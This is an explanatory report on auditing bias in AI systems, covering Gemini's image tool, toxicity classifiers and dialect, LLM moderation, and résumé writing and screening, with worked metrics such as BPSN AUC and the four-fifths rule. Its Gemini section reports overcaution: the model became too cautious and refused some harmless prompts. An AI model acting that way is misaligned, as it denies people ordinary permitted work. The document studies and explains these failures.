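In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people and tuned it to show a range of people. Users soon found that it did this even when the result was historically inaccurate. MobileSyrup reported that Gemini drew a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature by 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

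Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure the next day (Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce images of people of more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said Google had not intended Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the offensive and biased responses were "completely unacceptable".

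An audit that compared Gemini's pictures with an equal split would have given the historically inaccurate soldiers a good score. Because that prompt implies a correct answer, auditors can count errors instead. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a test of 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "CEO", leave sex and race open, and the others, such as "pope" or "samurai", imply one or the other. The test measures precision, the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, and recall, the share of the fitting groups that the model shows. A generator that draws both women and men as popes has a precision of 50% for sex, and one that draws only men as CEOs has a recall of 50%.

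Most of the nine models Friedrich and colleagues tested had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely added people who didn't fit the prompt but left out many who did. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but somewhat lower precision. The researchers then had a language model identify which attributes each prompt left open and rewrite the prompt before Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew it. This gave better precision and recall than either Firefly or Stable Diffusion 3.5 alone, so a generator can show a wider range of chief executives without also depicting popes as women. But the scores measure which groups appear, not how often, so a single woman among 100 chief executives may be enough for full recall. For prompts that leave these attributes open, it is still necessary to measure each group's share of the images.

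## Toxicity filters: false alarms on identity words and dialect

A toxicity classifier scores a comment by how likely readers are to find it abusive. Websites use the scores to decide which comments to delete, hide or show a moderator first. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

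### How an identity word becomes a warning sign

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw trained a neural network to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. Raters first labelled 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, marking a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The network then learned to predict these labels from the text.

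Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the team's test sample, then roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so a network that treated the word as a sign of abuse would be right more often than wrong on this data.

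A toxicity filter can raise false alarms even if every rater's label is correct. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had checked the accuracy of the labels and the model did well on its test data, but users still found false alarms.

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then put about 50 identity terms into template sentences and added up the gaps in false positive rates:

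Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate over all sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing the term t. The sum of the gaps fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Fifty gaps cannot add up to more than 50, so the sums presumably cover all ten training runs of each model. That would make the average gap about 15 percentage points before the change and 10 or 11 after it. Adding 4,620 random passages instead did not help, as the sum was 77.7. This is good evidence that bias in the training text caused part of the problem, because the gaps narrowed only when the team changed how the text used these words.

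### Dialect and the people who label

Some false alarms involve no identity words. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the second sentence is harmless in African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a study of two large collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and trained a classifier on each collection.

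| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| **First collection** | | |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Non-offensive tweets labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets labelled "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| **Second collection** | | |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Non-abusive tweets labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Abusive, hateful or spam tweets labelled "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

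In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it wrongly flagged almost half of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect. Accuracy hides this harm because most of the tweets were labeled offensive. Crowdworkers gave that label to 77% of the collection, and especially often to tweets in this dialect, so a classifier that flagged nearly every tweet would still score well.

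Sap and colleagues suspected that the labels were biased, so they asked new crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. They told some workers the tweet's likely dialect, asked others to consider the author's likely race, and gave the rest neither prompt. Workers with neither prompt said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. Workers with neither prompt found 26.9% of these tweets personally offensive, compared with 18.0% for those asked to consider race. Telling workers only the dialect did not significantly change how many tweets they found personally offensive.

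The experiment is fairly strong evidence of label bias, though three-quarters of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. It also means that 46.3% is probably too low, because the test counted the classifier as correct whenever it repeated a crowdworker's mistake. New labels might reduce the false alarms, but Sap and colleagues did not retrain a classifier to test this.

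### Three AUCs instead of one

For toxicity scores, the AUROC used for the chest X-ray models is usually called the AUC, and it measures how often a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one. A good overall AUC can hide the fact that a classifier scores every comment about one group too high. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore split the calculation into parts:

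1. Choose a group, such as gay people. Comments that mention it are the subgroup, and all others are the background.
2. Divide both sets into toxic and non-toxic comments.
3. Calculate the **subgroup AUC**, which compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the subgroup.
4. Calculate the **background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC**, which compares toxic comments from the background with non-toxic ones from the subgroup. A low value predicts false alarms for the subgroup.
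5. Calculate the converse, the **background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC**, which compares non-toxic background comments with toxic subgroup ones. A low value predicts missed abuse.

Six invented scores illustrate the difference.

| Comment | Set | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult to gay people | Subgroup | Toxic | 0.95 |
| "I am a gay man" | Subgroup | Non-toxic | 0.80 |
| An insult to another user | Background | Toxic | 0.70 |
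| A question about a source | Background | Non-toxic | 0.30 |
| A corrected date | Background | Non-toxic | 0.20 |
| A thank-you | Background | Non-toxic | 0.10 |

Two toxic and four non-toxic comments make eight pairs, and the classifier puts seven of them in the right order.

| Metric | Pairs in the right order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Subgroup AUC | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
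| BPSN AUC | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |
| BNSP AUC | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the insult to another user also removes "I am a gay man", so the false positive rate is 100% for the subgroup and zero for the background. The subgroup AUC does not detect this because it depends only on the order of the subgroup's two scores, which is correct even though both scores are too high.

Perspective had the same pattern. On 77,000 template sentences, an early version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay" but a BPSN AUC of 0.57. For "homosexual" the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. After Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data, the BPSN AUCs rose to 0.84 and 0.91. On real comments the improvement was mostly limited to short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most examples,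 so testing only on templates would have overestimated it.

A high BPSN AUC does not rule out over-scoring either. For "queer" it was 0.98 in the later version, but a fourth metric, which compares harmless sentences with each other, implies that those containing "queer" scored higher than the rest about 88% of the time. If a website lowered its threshold, they would be the first harmless sentences removed.

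These metrics replaced the team's earlier "pinned AUC", which compared a group's comments with a sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), by the same team, reports that it does not work when some groups have a larger share of toxic comments than others, as they usually do in real data.

### From a filter to a gap in the corpus

Developers also use filters to clean the web text used to train language models. In 29 of the 223 studies that Hartmann and colleagues classified by use, researchers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. If label bias causes the filter to wrongly flag text in a dialect, that dialect will be underrepresented in the language model's training data.

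The best measurements come from a cruder filter, the blocklist used to build C4, a large collection of web text. The filter dropped every page that contained a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Pages mentioning sexual orientation were also more likely to be removed than pages mentioning race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

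However, the blocklist explains only part of the gap. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents left in C4, and judging by the removal rates, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the scarcity came from the web pages collected or from earlier cleaning steps, unless the dialect detector, which was trained on tweets, misses the dialect in longer documents.

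Filters for text "quality" can also exclude some people's writing, though the evidence concerns wealth and place more than race. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest; for example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. The filter did not distinguish reliable from unreliable news sites.

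Neither study trained one language model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, so the harm to speakers of the missing dialects is unmeasured. Developers who evaluated their models with Perspective were also unlikely to notice this harm, because the evaluation penalised the same language that the filter had removed. Hartmann and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing loop, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative, and they did not measure whether the gap grows from one generation of models to the next.

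### Moderation by large language models

Platforms are now replacing such classifiers with large language models that apply a written policy. In one recent test, these models mostly did not treat identity words as signs of hate. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four models 421 template sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful text and on harmless text. Most differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the wording was held constant.

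The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants, whom the definition does not mention, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

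The counterfactual test leaves out false alarms on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Across the whole test set, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors were reclaimed slurs. Because most other groups have no equivalent sentences, Wang and Song attribute the disparity to the make-up of the test set. That explanation is reasonable if the question is whether the word "Black" causes the errors. But Black users do write such sentences, and a platform that deletes them treats those users worse even if the word is not the cause.

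Toxicity filters still struggle with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared eight language-model systems with community members' judgements of 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Agreement was low overall and, for the slur reclaimed by Black communities, near or below chance for almost every system. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, since the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group the slur targets. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Explaining reclaimed use in the prompt helped some models and made others worse. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, to allow reclaimed language, its violation scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

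### False alarms and missed abuse

When a system deletes comments automatically, evaluators should first check the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless comments the system deletes. They should calculate it at the threshold in use, both by the group a comment mentions and by the commenter's dialect. A breakdown by group alone would have missed the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues found.

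Other metrics mislead because toxicity is more common in comments about some groups than others. In the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 28% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% overall. Suppose a filter catches 80% of toxic comments everywhere, but wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about gay people and 10% of other harmless comments. Its precision is about 61% for comments about gay people and 41% for the rest, so it appears to treat comments about gay people better, even though it wrongly flags harmless ones twice as often. Demographic parity is also unsuitable, because it requires the filter to remove the same share of comments from each set. If that share were 8%, the filter could catch at most 29% of the toxic comments that mention gay people.

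A filter can also easily achieve a low false positive rate by leaving abuse online. If 2,800 of 10,000 comments about gay people are toxic, cutting the false positive rate from 20% to 10% would spare 720 harmless comments. If the filter missed 40% of toxic comments instead of 20% as a result, another 560 would stay up, many of them aimed at the people the change was meant to help. Evaluators therefore need to report the false negative rate for abuse against each group alongside the false positive rate.

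Commercial moderation services wrongly flag posts about some groups and also miss hate against the same groups. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of these services in *Lost in Moderation*. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenged hate speech, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed without slurs or explicit insults, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

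Adjusting the threshold cannot fix both errors. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that for the conventional classifiers it tested, including Perspective, no threshold both caught most hate speech and avoided flagging large amounts of other text. The classifiers ranked hateful posts near the top, so they are more useful for deciding what moderators read first. Ranking can also be unfair, however. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a website reviews every comment before publishing it, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" could appear sooner than others.

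## Language models that write and screen résumés

Job applicants now use chatbots to write their résumés, and employers use language models to score or rank them. Estimates of how many employers automate hiring vary with what is counted. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that about one organisation in four uses automation or AI in hiring, while Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, say that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. The larger figure covers all kinds of hiring software, including software without a language model.

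Error rates are of little use here because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers therefore rely on the counterfactual test and the impact ratio, which don't need this information.

### The counterfactual audit

Researchers used this method to detect discrimination by human recruiters before language models existed. They send employers invented applications that are equally good but carry different names, and count the replies. In the largest US study of this kind, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021. Employers discriminated against distinctively Black names for about 7% of the positions.

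With a language model, the audit is cheap and the two applications can be exactly the same:

1. The auditor takes a job description and a résumé.
2. The auditor makes two copies of the résumé that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated gender.
3. The model scores each copy separately, several times over, because its answers vary.
4. The auditor subtracts one average score from the other.

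If the same résumé averages 78 out of 100 with a man's name and 76 with a woman's, the counterfactual gap is 2 points, and the name must have caused it. Few fairness metrics support such a firm conclusion about cause. But a name can also suggest age, class or religion, so the effect of the name may not be due to sex or race alone.

### Bias in writing and bias in screening

*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in PNAS in November 2026, audited how language models write and screen résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per occupation from each model, and assigned the applicant's gender at random. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4,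 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek 3.2, Mistral Large 3, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to predict whether each résumé was for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Hiding applicants' names from a screening model therefore doesn't hide their gender, at least when a language model wrote the résumés.

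A screening model could give a woman's résumé a lower score because of how a language model wrote it or because it states that she is a woman. To separate these effects, a researcher can vary the wording and the stated gender independently.

| | Applicant described as a man | Applicant described as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| Text written for a woman | 78 | 77 |

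Changing only the stated gender lowers the score by 1 point, which is bias in screening, and changing only the text lowers it by 2 points, which is bias in writing. A woman who asks the model for a résumé and then applies to an employer that screens with the same model loses 3 points. The Bocconi researchers found that models could score the same document differently when its stated gender changed, and that the wording the models had chosen also affected the scores.

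Averaged over all occupations, women's and men's scores were almost the same. But in occupations where women hold less than 10% of jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men, and where they hold more than 80%, they scored higher by a similar amount. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School comments in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

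An auditor can avoid this cancellation by averaging the size of the gaps and ignoring their direction. Gaps of −2.7% and +2.7% then average 2.7% instead of zero. But chance differences no longer cancel either, so even a perfectly fair model gets a result above zero. The auditor therefore has to compare the result with what random labels would produce.

Even a gap of 2.7% can matter, because employers often use scores to decide who makes a shortlist. In the study's simulation of hiring, women in occupations where less than 10% of workers are women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. How serious that is depends on how many people pass. The impact ratio is 0.90 if 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, but 0.52 if 10% of men and 5.2% of women pass. With this gap, the ratio falls below 0.8 whenever fewer than 24% of men pass.

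Pay recommendations did not average out in the same way. When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. A woman who trusts the model's figure as objective may ask for too little, unaware that a man would have received different advice. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified but still recommended lower pay for them, so an audit of hiring scores alone would have shown only an advantage for women.

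Asking the models to be gender-neutral barely reduced the bias, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by over 20% in every kind of occupation. Detailed information about the applicant's education and experience made the résumés more alike, presumably because the models had less to invent, but the bias in screening remained.

Stanford University (2025) reports a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés that portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men. ChatGPT also rated older men's résumés higher, even when the initial information was the same.

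Carrasco Farré says the models reflect the labour market they learned from, which would be corpus bias. Each sex did worse where it is in the minority, which fits that explanation. The evidence is indirect because the researchers varied the prompts, not the training data. The study used only English text and the US labour market, and it didn't follow real applicants.

### Dialect without a name

A person's writing can reveal their group even when the application doesn't state it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, in some cases with the same meaning, and asked about the person who had written each text. No prompt mentioned race.

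The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more negative traits. When asked about Black people directly, they gave much more positive answers. Training on human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions without removing the prejudice against the dialect, so a test that used only direct questions would have missed it.

The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results are now of little use for judging particular products. The test also differs from résumé screening, since few people write a résumé in dialect. It is more relevant to recorded interviews or informal written answers, where applicants speak or write more freely.

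### Why audits disagree

Some audits find that language models favour men, and others find that they favour women. Carrasco Farré thinks the Bocconi result explains the contradiction, because the occupations a study includes determine how much opposite gaps cancel out. This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain the audit by Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026). They switched only the gender on more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican résumés and found a bias towards women for chief financial officer, which is not a traditionally female job.

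Differences between models are often larger than the effects auditors look for. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get an interview, using 332,044 real job advertisements. Depending on the model, the woman was chosen between 1.4% and 87.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected under equal treatment. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, and women did better in occupations associated with women, as in the Bocconi study.

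Some of the variation may come from later training, when developers teach a model how to behave after it has learned from text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *JobFair* that models scoring résumés showed "reverse gender hiring bias and overdebiasing". *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) takes this as a sign that later training can over-compensate, but adds that most researchers have tested only finished models. To locate the cause, researchers would need to run the same audit on one model before and after each stage of training.

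The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes a study in which three language models ranked résumés and showed bias by race and gender. Brookings says that the discrimination was especially strong against Black men. The models were built for retrieval: they turned job descriptions and résumés into lists of numbers and looked for the closest matches. They did not write a judgement of each candidate, so they may have had no equivalent of the later training that teaches chatbots to give fair answers.

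A model's bias can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid discrimination could remove the bias. The instruction stopped working when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. An employer who relied on the simple test would wrongly believe the model was unbiased. This is a case of deployment mismatch, because the prompt in use differs from the one in the test.

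Results also depend on how the application signals an applicant's group. When the Bocconi researchers used men's and women's names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Karvonen and Marks found that models could also infer race from the college an applicant had attended.

Audits that test only one attribute can miss a bias against people with a particular combination of two, such as race and gender. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which models rated women and people of colour above white men when only names and pronouns changed. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) covers an audit of five models in which women had an advantage but Black men did not. Comparing all women with all men in that audit would have made the penalty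 for Black men look like a general preference for women.

Finally, a model may treat two applicants almost equally when it scores them but very unequally when it has to choose between them. Suppose it gives a woman's résumé 8.01 out of 10 and an identical résumé with a man's name 8.00. If it had to pick one, it could pick the woman every time, despite the negligible gap in scores. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The Manhattan Institute reports that models preferred women's names in such pairs but treated the sexes nearly equally when they scored résumés one at a time.

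When models choose between two candidates, they tend to favour whichever comes first in the prompt. Auditors therefore show each pair in both orders. But a model that always chose the first candidate would pick women and men equally often and pass the audit without using the résumés at all.

An auditor should therefore copy the employer's set-up as closely as possible, including the model, the full prompt and whether the model scores or ranks résumés. Present evidence gives little support to any general claim that language models favour women, or men, in hiring.

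### Stereotypes learned from feedback

Most audits test a model on each application separately. An employer might instead let a model make a series of hiring decisions and tell it how each one turned out. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They asked models to assign members of different groups to jobs and gave them feedback on their choices. The groups did not differ in ability, and the models could not have learned stereotypes about them from text because the researchers had invented them.

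The models nevertheless came to treat the groups as suited to different jobs and divided the work between them more unequally than human participants did. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models.

The cause is too little exploration. Suppose people from every group would succeed in every job 90% of the time. A model chooses someone from group A for an engineering job, the person does well, and the model chooses from group A again for the next one. The results stay good, so the model has little reason to try group B. After twenty such decisions, each sensible given the data it had, the model has a long record of successful engineers from group A and has never chosen anyone from group B.

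This resembles a feedback loop, since the models' choices determine the evidence for their later ones. It isn't strictly one, because the record sits in the prompt and nobody retrains the models. Rewarding the models for exploring reduced the bias most reliably. A counterfactual audit at the start would have found nothing, because the models had no preference yet. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to repeat the test after the models had made many decisions.

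### The four-fifths rule

Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants, which none of these experiments did. They used records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The company's software scored applicants on 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Because the software scored games rather than text, the results are not direct evidence about language models, but they show what an auditor can learn from real decisions and how pooling those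 decisions can mislead.

The software recommended 58% of applicants on average. With about 2,400 applications per position, an employer was unlikely to look at the rest, so Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

US regulators use the **four-fifths rule** as a warning sign of discrimination. If a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the result counts as **adverse impact**, which may lead to an investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination.

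Suppose an employer selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 240 of 400 white applicants. The selection rates are 45% and 60%, so the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. To check whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor divides it by its standard error. If p is the selection rate for everyone together, here 285 / 500 or 57%, then

z = (0.45 − 0.60) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/100 + 1/400)) = −2.7

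A z value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, so this is adverse impact. If the employer had selected 9 of 20 Black applicants and 48 of 80 white applicants, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but z would be −1.2. Small employers can therefore have low impact ratios without meeting the standard for adverse impact.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar pooled results and found no cause for concern.

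When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 17.6%, showed adverse impact on Black applicants. With hundreds of tests, some of these findings could be due to chance. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 82 of the 772 positions, or 10.6%, remained. The corrected share was 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

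The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, almost 26% of the total from that group. If the software had recommended those applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. That implies an average gap in recommendation rates of about 29 percentage points at these positions, compared with 5.8 points in the pooled data.

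Pooling results across employers hides such gaps by diluting them. Suppose four employers each receive 100 Black and 100 white applicants. Three select 60% of both groups, while the fourth selects 60% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants. Together they select 240 of 400 white applicants and 210 of 400 Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio is 0.875, although the ratio at the fourth employer is 0.5. Grouping the positions in the pymetrics data by occupation did not solve the problem. Only the architecture and engineering group had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

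The US guidelines apply to each job, so the separate test is closer to their purpose. But official guidance on New York City's hiring algorithm law describes an audit in which a vendor combines data from several employers. A vendor could follow that guidance and pass, as pymetrics would have here. Federal enforcement is also uncertain, since a 2025 executive order called into question the legal theory behind the rule.

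About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. They probably did undercount the affected applicants, but the effect on the percentage of affected positions is harder to predict, because applicants who didn't report their race may have had different results.

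The study doesn't establish why the gaps arose. The games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before use. External researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included this constraint. If a model passes before use but fails with real applicants, the cause may be deployment mismatch, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those in the vendor's tests. Alternatively, the client may have chosen its current employees, whom the model learns to prefer, through biased hiring. Comparing each model's impact ratio before and after deployment would help distinguish these explanations.

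### Rejection by many employers

When many employers buy screening software from the same vendor, an applicant whom the software scores badly may be rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues call this **systemic rejection**. Among people who applied for jobs through the vendor pymetrics, 10% of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten.

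If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, and the decisions were independent, the chance of being rejected from all of four positions would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. For ten positions, it would be less than 0.02%. This calculation is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but systemic rejection was also significantly more common than chance would produce in a comparison that used each position's actual rate.

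The decisions were related because they relied on much of the same evidence. Twelve of the games were used for every position, and applicants could play them only once every 330 days, so one bad session could count against a person for most of a year. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice.

Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the study by Kline and colleagues and found no such excess. The number of applicants who failed everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect, because that study used invented applicants for entry-level US jobs and counted replies from employers, but it suggests that employers' decisions about the same applicant are more independent in ordinary recruitment.

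The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models to test whether some people ought to be rejected repeatedly because they are unsuited to the work. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so the vendor's software did not reject anyone for everything, although nobody can apply for every job. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed to try 25 positions to reduce the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

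The impact ratio compares groups, so it cannot detect whether the same individuals are rejected by every employer. Suppose two employers each reject half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. If the employers decide independently, 25% of each group are rejected by both, compared with 50% if they use the same model. The impact ratio is 1 in either case. Employers that screen with the same few language models could cause this problem, but measuring it would require records that track applicants across employers.

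### Choosing between the two metrics

Three invented screening tools illustrate how the metrics can disagree.

| Screening tool | Counterfactual gap for a woman's name | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Marks women down, but the women who apply are better qualified | −5 points | 1.0 |
| Ignores names, but marks down career breaks, which more women have | 0 | 0.7 |
| Marks women down for engineering and up for nursing, with results pooled | 0 | 1.0 |

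The counterfactual test detects the first tool's unfair treatment of women, even though the tool selects them as often as men. It misses the second tool's problem because changing the name on a résumé doesn't remove the career break. An auditor could also vary career breaks in the test, but only if they already suspected that breaks affected the results. The impact ratio flags the second tool without requiring that suspicion, but it doesn't show what caused the gap or whether career breaks are relevant to the job. Both metrics miss the third tool's problem unless the auditor calculates them separately for each occupation.

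An impact ratio also depends on who applies, which depends partly on who saw the advertisement. If an employer attracts many more unqualified men than unqualified women, women's selection rate will look good even if the tool marks every woman down. The counterfactual test doesn't have this weakness because it compares each application with an altered copy of itself.

For a position with few applicants, the counterfactual test may be the only practical choice. An impact ratio based on 20 people will rarely be statistically significant, but an auditor can make as many copies of an application as the counterfactual test needs. A large employer has enough applicants to use both methods, and can run the counterfactual test on its own past applications with the same prompt it uses for screening.

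## Chat assistants: what stereotype benchmarks do and do not show

People mostly use chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write or explain things. These tasks usually involve no decision from which to calculate a selection rate and have no single correct answer from which to calculate an error rate. Developers have therefore relied on stereotype benchmarks, standard sets of short test items that measure whether a model links groups to traits such as criminality or skill at maths. These benchmarks are inexpensive to run and make models easy to compare, but there is little evidence that they predict how an assistant treats its users.

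### From word lists to sentence pairs

Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. They adapted it from a psychological test of people's unconscious associations and applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The researcher chooses two sets of target words, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words and female words. Each target word w then gets a score:

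s(w) = average similarity of w to the male words − average similarity of w to the female words

If "salary" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.20 to the female words, its score is 0.10. The test adds up the scores of the career words and subtracts those of the family words, so a large positive result means the embeddings link men with careers and women with families.

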